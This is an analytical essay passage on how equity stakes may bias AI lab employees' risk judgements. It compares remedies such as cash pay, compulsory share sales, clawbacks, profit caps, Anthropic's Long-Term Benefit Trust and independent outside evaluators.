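Share prices often jump because a new model is good, and that news could also change everyone's forecasts. The researchers would therefore compare employees on the same team who hear the same news but own different amounts. Funding rounds create such pairs by accident. Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion to $965 billion in the spring of 2026. If the company sets its grants in dollars, someone granted $4 million just before the rise got nearly three times as many shares as someone granted the same amount just after it. By the listing, the first grant would have been worth about $17 million and the second about $6 million, ignoring the new shares issued in between. Anthropic doesn't negotiate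 its offers, according to Axios, so differences in bargaining skill shouldn't bias the comparison.

Suppose both groups had forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe shortly before the listing and again a month later. If the average fell from 12% to 9% among the people with more shares, and from 10% to 9% among the others, the extra two-point fall would be the best estimate of the money's effect. The one-point fall in both groups could be due to news. If individual forecasts typically move by about 10 points between surveys, the researchers would need about 400 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's August poll was large enough in total, but probably didn't include that many people hired within a few weeks of the funding round.

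If employees began to speak more critically once their shares had vested, that would suggest that fear of losing the shares had kept them quiet. A study of sales would need to compare employees by when and how much they were allowed to sell, because those who choose to sell may already be less optimistic. If views didn't change after a sale, that wouldn't rule out an effect of the shares, since the Israeli voters kept their new opinions after they had cashed out.

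The survey should ask about remedies as well as danger, since public statements by Anthropic's leaders suggest that equity may influence views on remedies more than views on danger. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), which surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 American voters, has a suitable question. It offers a choice between pausing AI progress, slowing it, keeping the present speed and accelerating. It would help to ask lab staff this question twice, once about all labs and once about their own lab acting alone.

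No lab has published data like these. Google came closest in 2006, when it let researchers compare employees' grants with their answers about job satisfaction. Anthropic could probably collect such data, because its *Claude at Work Survey*, an internal questionnaire about how staff use AI, collects each person's name, team and start date, and the company already has records of employees' shares. Keeping people in such a study is also possible. The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned a panel of American adults about AI in early 2026 and interviewed 93% of them again that summer.

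Employees might not tell their employer under their own names that they expect its product to kill people, so an outside body would have to hold the answers. Anthropic already has one set of forecasts from before the listing, in the August poll. If it kept a code linking each answer to a person, it could ask the same people the same questions before and after February, when staff may sell another 35% of their stock.

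## Pay arrangements that could protect safety judgements

Researchers would need years of surveys to measure how much owning shares biases lab employees. In the meantime, a lab that takes the risk seriously could change how it pays its evaluators. Banks, governments and accounting firms have already tried several possible changes.

### Cash instead of equity

In 2024 Adam Scholl proposed that labs replace equity with cash for staff who judge risk. He pointed out that nearly everyone whose job was to warn of danger stood to lose a lot of money by doing so. An evaluator who earns, say, $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equity a year would instead get $900,000 in cash, whatever happened to the share price.

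People who discussed the idea worried about the cost. One put a mid-level engineer's pay at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so paying 1,000 such people entirely in cash would take nearly $600 million more in cash a year. That objection was serious in 2024 but is much weaker now. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds before the listing at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. The proposal also covers only the people who judge risk. Replacing the equity of 100 evaluators with cash would cost about $57 million a year, roughly eight hours of Anthropic's revenue that quarter.

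The evaluators would probably bear the larger cost. Someone who got $4 million of Anthropic shares just before the spring 2026 funding round had about $17 million by the listing, while someone paid $4 million in cash still had $4 million. A lab could offer a premium, but few would have offered one large enough to cover that difference. Good candidates might avoid the job, and a researcher who wanted to move into evaluation would have to give up her future equity grants.

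A lab would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. If it pays only its testers in cash, executives with large shareholdings still decide what to do about the results. Some people discussing the proposal wanted no technical or policy employee to hold equity, but that would bring back most of the cost.

One commenter made a case for letting evaluators keep their equity. An evaluator who owns shares loses money when she recommends a delay, so her colleagues have more reason to believe her. They may also take bad news better from someone they regard as one of their own. Another commenter replied that the company should respond to the size of the risk, whatever the evaluator sacrificed to report it. The first agreed in principle but didn't expect labs to work that well, and still preferred cash overall. Neither mentioned that, by the same reasoning, owning shares makes an evaluator's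 approvals less believable, and a lab that keeps releasing models presumably gets far more approvals than warnings.

There is no direct test of paying evaluators in cash rather than equity. The nearest evidence is that drug trials with a shareholding author reported favourable results more often, but that result was fragile. Pay at the labs doesn't provide a test either, because safety staff have been offered equity too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered it to them in job advertisements in 2024, and Carlsmith got Anthropic shares in late 2025 for work on how Claude should behave.

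### Selling shares into a diversified fund

Paying an evaluator in cash doesn't affect the shares she already owns. Suppose she has $10 million in unsold shares and is assessing a model whose delay would cut the company's value by 5%. The delay would cost her $500,000. If the lab had made her sell 80% of her shares and put the money in an index fund, which owns small stakes in hundreds of companies, the delay would cost her $100,000.

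She could lose future pay as well as her shares. The table assumes that the lab has promised her another $4 million of shares over the next four years, and that a critical report lowers her chance of a promotion worth $2 million by 10 percentage points. The figure for her colleagues' loss is based on the value of Anthropic employees' equity at the offer price.

| Loss if she gets the release delayed | Before the sale | After the sale |
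|---|---|---|
| Shares she owns | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Shares promised for later years | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Lower chance of promotion | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Colleagues' equity | $12 billion | $12 billion |

Selling 80% of her shares therefore removes less than half of her own $900,000 loss, and none of her colleagues'.

The index fund also contains AI companies. If her lab makes up 2% of the fund, the delay costs her another $8,000, which hardly matters. But if companies that depend on AI make up 40% of the fund and an industry-wide slowdown cuts their value by 5%, she loses $160,000 on the fund. An evaluator who advises legislators on such a slowdown would need a fund that excludes those companies.

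US federal law already makes it a crime for an official to take part in a specific decision that would directly affect a company whose shares she owns, unless the holding is small or she has a waiver. She can step aside from the decision or sell the shares. If she sells on the government's instructions and buys a diversified fund or Treasury bonds, she can postpone the tax on her gains. A lab can't offer its staff that tax break. Stepping aside wouldn't work well at a lab either, since nearly everyone who could replace a researcher also owns shares in the lab.

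Such limits proved unpopular at the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency. After newspapers reported in 2003 that some of its scientists were taking large fees from drug companies, the agency announced limits on drug and biotechnology shares that would have affected thousands of employees. Many complained that the limits would drive good scientists away. The final rules, in 2005, capped the holdings of the most senior staff and their immediate families at $15,000 in any one such company, and were looser for everyone else. With a $15,000 holding, a 5% fall in the share price would cost the owner $750.

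These rules clearly reduce the money at stake, but there is little evidence on whether they improve decisions. The Israeli share experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do, because people who had sold their shares voted much like people who still held them. Selling shares would probably help more before an evaluator starts the job than after several years in it.

Insider-trading law could also restrict evaluators' share sales, unless the lab fixes the sale dates in advance. Evaluators then wouldn't choose when to sell, and investors would learn nothing from the sales. Anthropic would have to loosen its lock-up for these employees, who otherwise couldn't sell 80% of their shares until well into 2027.

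### Longer deferral and clawback

Some reformers would make people hold their shares for longer. Suppose an executive has $10 million in shares, and a release would raise the price by 5% at once. The release could also cause an accident that would halve the price, with a 2% chance of this happening within one year and a 10% chance within seven. On average, she would gain about $395,000 from the release if she could sell after one year, but lose about $25,000 if she had to wait seven, which would give her a reason to oppose it.

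A clawback, a company's right to take back pay already granted or delivered, has a similar effect. After the 2008 crisis, European regulators made banks defer a large part of their senior staff's bonuses. Britain made its most senior bankers wait up to seven years for theirs and required banks to be able to claw bonuses back for at least as long. It shortened the wait in 2025. It is hard to tell whether these rules made banks safer, because regulators were also forcing banks to hold more capital.

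Companies sometimes use clawbacks. Wells Fargo's board took about $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, after the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. But the board acted only after regulators had fined the bank and the scandal was public. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required every listed company to recover certain executive pay that was based on misstated accounts. The rule now applies to Anthropic, but it doesn't cover an executive who misjudged the danger of a model.

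Edmans and colleagues found that chief executives cut investment when more of their shares were about to vest, which supports longer deferral. But deferral can't help with a risk that executives have convinced themselves isn't there, as shown by the bank chiefs who kept their shares and lost heavily in 2008.

Deferring equity pay would worsen an evaluator's conflict of interest, because it keeps her exposed to the share price for longer. Deferral suits the people who decide on releases better than the people who advise them.

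Clawback can also silence people. OpenAI's 2024 departure agreements were so threatening because the company had the power to cancel vested units, and a lab that could take back the shares of anyone who "harmed the company" would have the same power. A safer clause would name the conduct that triggers it, such as hiding a test result. It would also exclude criticism of the company and leave the decision to directors who aren't managers.

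### Bonuses for safety

A lab could instead pay people for good safety results. Software companies do this successfully by paying outsiders for each security flaw they find, and more for serious ones. Other engineers can reproduce the flaw, so the company can verify what it is paying for.

Most safety judgements at a lab are hard to measure, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that people will neglect whatever the bonus doesn't measure. A team with a bonus for passing safety tests has a reason to choose easy ones. If the bonus is for finding problems, the team may report many small problems and spend little time on a large one that is hard to prove.

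Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, tied part of its executives' pay to keeping worker injuries low. In 2010 the rig exploded, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. Transocean still called 2010 its best year for safety, because its overall incident rate had been low, and awarded its executives part of their safety bonus. The executives later gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. An AI lab that based bonuses on how often its models had minor failures could similarly misjudge the risk of a rare disaster.

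### Pay that a disaster would destroy

Economists use the term inside debt for pay that works like a loan from an employee to her company. The company owes her a fixed sum in the future, such as a pension, and she may lose it if the company fails.

Suppose a lab owes an executive $1 million, payable in ten years. She is considering a release that would raise the share price by 5% but add 2 percentage points to the chance that the company collapses. She would gain nothing from the higher share price and lose $20,000 on average from the added risk. If she held $1 million in shares instead, she would gain about $29,000 on average.

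Studies of American companies have generally found that those whose chief executives hold more inside debt take fewer risks. But a cautious board may both choose this kind of pay and avoid risky projects, so the pay may not be the cause. The case of Credit Suisse shows that this kind of pay isn't enough by itself. The bank gave thousands of its managers bonuses that would become worthless if regulators wiped out its riskiest bonds. It still got into such trouble that the Swiss government arranged its sale to a rival in March 2023, and the managers lost those bonuses.

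An AI disaster might not bankrupt a lab with more than $100 billion in the bank, so the contract would need a trigger other than bankruptcy, such as the definition of a catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. But anyone with such pay would still have a reason to deny that her lab had caused the damage. The pay also wouldn't give her any more reason to fear a catastrophe that killed her, because she would lose everything anyway.

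### Equity that pays only if AI goes well

One person who discussed Scholl's proposal suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world built AI that safely made life enormously better. An employee would then no longer gain from a profitable but harmful product.

No company seems to have tried this. Somebody would have to decide whether AI had gone well, perhaps decades later, and thousands of rich employees would have a financial interest in the answer. The arrangement could also encourage racing, because a 50-year-old employee who is paid only after AI has transformed the world may want that to happen while she can still enjoy the money. The lab could limit the problem by releasing ordinary shares on a fixed future date unless an independent panel had found that its models caused serious harm, but that is close to a long deferral with clawback.

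### Profit caps

OpenAI tried to weaken the profit motive in 2019 by capping what investors and employees could earn. Its first investors could make at most 100 times their money. It removed the caps when it restructured in 2025.

A cap matters only when the shares have done very well. If an employee gets units worth $100,000 with a cap of 20 times that value, she can never receive more than $2 million. While the units are worth $500,000, a 5% fall costs her $25,000, as it would without a cap. If they would be worth $3 million without the cap, a 5% fall costs her nothing, so the conflict is gone.

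Her incentives differ most from an ordinary shareholder's when her units are worth exactly $2 million. A release equally likely to raise their uncapped value by half or cut it by 40% is a good bet for an ordinary shareholder. The capped employee can only lose from it, so she opposes it, as the cap's designers would want. But Weiss points out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that she would also oppose giving up money now for a larger gain later. Stricter safety standards may well require that, if they lower profits this year but protect the company's reputation for the next ten.

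Weiss also doubts that caps restrain the investors who matter most. Large technology companies often invest in AI start-ups to get early access to technology or to win business. A cloud company that sells computing to a lab profits from the lab's growth even if a cap limits the company's return on the lab's shares.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Changing an evaluator's pay achieves little if the people who read her report have billions of dollars at stake. A company could instead give the final say to people who own no shares, which is part of the idea behind Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

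Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to supplement its status as a public benefit corporation, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). That status alone gives directors little reason to put the public ahead of profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

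The trust owns a single share of Class T stock, which pays nothing but lets it elect a majority of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees when Anthropic published its registration statement: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

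The trustees can't stop a release themselves. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) says the trust can delay or halt a model on safety grounds, but this doesn't match the registration statement. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and replace directors who ignore a danger, but that may be too slow for a decision about next week's release.

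The trustees are meant to have no stake, but the directors they choose may have one. Anthropic's lock-up terms allowed first-day sales by directors who aren't founders, so some directors may well own shares. The trust can also lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the trust had filled only three of its four places on the seven-member board in October 2026. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. In a tie, the chief executive had the casting vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

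### Who can overrule the trust

The seven co-founders control most of the votes that the trust doesn't hold. They jointly own a company that holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

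Because Class F has no financial value, a founder doesn't need a fortune in ordinary shares to keep power. Lichtenberg notes that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. At the offer price, that would reduce a founder's holding from $19.9 billion to about $400 million, and a 5% fall in the share price would cost them $20 million instead of nearly $1 billion. The reason founders often give for keeping their shares, that they need them to protect the company's mission, doesn't apply here.

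It is less clear which limited matters Anthropic lets employees vote on with their Class E stock. An earlier Business Standard report, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), described a plan for employees to cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI says the votes cover "specified protections". Mowshowitz describes the broadest power, reading the arrangement as letting employees join the founders to overrule the trust.

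These accounts are compatible if changing the trust's powers is one of the limited matters. That would be a significant change from before the listing, when loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and the trust's special stock could be converted into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent. The trust agreement might have contained a way to dissolve the trust, but Anthropic hadn't published the agreement.

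If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule the trustees have a large financial stake in the share price. At $83 a share, the founders and staff together held about $375 billion, so a delay that cut the company's value by 5% would cost them nearly $19 billion. Requiring both groups to agree gives some protection, since employees could refuse to help the founders weaken the trust. But at OpenAI in November 2023, almost all the staff sided with the chief executive within days. The protection depends heavily on details such as the size of the majority needed and whether a recent hire's vote counts as much as that of someone who joined in 2021.

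### Whether directors without shares can hold out

OpenAI's board is the best-known test of this approach, and it went badly. Three of the four directors who removed Sam Altman owned no equity in the company. The four had full legal control, but within five days they gave way to pressure from staff and Microsoft.

Weiss's argument predicts this kind of result. A company needs money, computing and expertise, and whoever supplies them has power over the directors, regardless of the charter. Even directors who care only about the public may give way if the company would otherwise fail. Ann Lipton, a law professor whom Tangermann quotes, similarly thinks that Anthropic's need for money will be the real limit on any public-spirited decision by the trust or the founders.

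Outside directors may also lack the knowledge to judge a model, which Weiss distinguishes from a conflict of interest. A director with no shares could approve a dangerous release because she didn't understand the test results, while a founder with $19.9 billion might have understood them. Mowshowitz regards Anthropic's trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and none of the four trustees built a career in AI research. The trustees' expertise will matter more as founders leave, because he expects the trust to run the company once enough of them have gone.

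A safety committee on a company's board could protect evaluators if it also decided their pay and promotions, because they would have less to fear from managers whose product they had criticised. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want the law to require every AI start-up to have a board safety committee. Anthropic has set one up voluntarily. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust apparently chose both.

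### Evaluators from outside the company

Labs can also let outsiders test their models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting embedded evaluators. These evaluators work inside the company, but their careers don't depend on it, they needn't own its shares, and its staff aren't their colleagues in the usual sense.

Accountants have long been barred from owning shares in the American listed companies they audit, although an investigation published in 2000 found more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers alone. Even without shares, auditors' fees gave them a conflict of interest. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, over half of it for work other than the audit, and Andersen approved accounts that hid the company's debts. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they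 audit. It also transferred the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors.

Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a more thorough remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For randomly selected factories, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a common fund, and some of their readings were checked. These auditors reported more truthfully than the others, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

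An AI evaluator's job is harder, because nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe by repeating a measurement. She also needs the lab's permission to see its models. The former METR employee who had signed OpenAI's release recalled wanting the labs' trust, and an organisation that a lab can shut out has a reason to avoid offending it. A regulator or an industry fund could assign the evaluators and guarantee their access, so that it no longer depended on the lab's invitation.

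### Ranking the proposals

The table orders the proposals by the evidence for them. The last column refers to an evaluator unless it mentions executives or directors.

| Arrangement | Evidence | Conflict removed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators whom the lab neither picks nor pays | Fairly strong, from a randomised experiment on pollution audits | Nearly all, if their access is secure |
| Deferral and clawback | Moderate for executives, from vesting dates | Some of executives' short-term motive; makes an evaluator's conflict worse |
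| Compulsory sale | Long use in government and auditing, few tests of results | Most of the loss on shares already owned |
| Cash pay | Indirect | The loss on future grants |
| Inside debt | Weak, and Credit Suisse failed with it | Some of executives' motive, for disasters they would survive |
| Directors without shares | Weak, with one prominent failure | Potentially most of it among directors, if they can resist staff and investors |
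| Profit caps | Very little | None until the shares have soared |
| Equity that pays only if AI goes well | None | Unknown |
| Safety bonuses | Good only where others can verify the result | None, and may add a new conflict |

Compulsory sale and cash pay have less evidence behind them than deferral, but they would do much more to protect an evaluator's judgement, and a lab could adopt both within months. Together they would cut the amount the evaluator in the earlier example stood to lose from $900,000 to $300,000. If the board's safety committee also decided her promotion and ignored what the delay had cost, her potential loss would fall to $100,000. Her colleagues would still stand to lose $12 billion, which is the main reason to have outsiders check her work as well.
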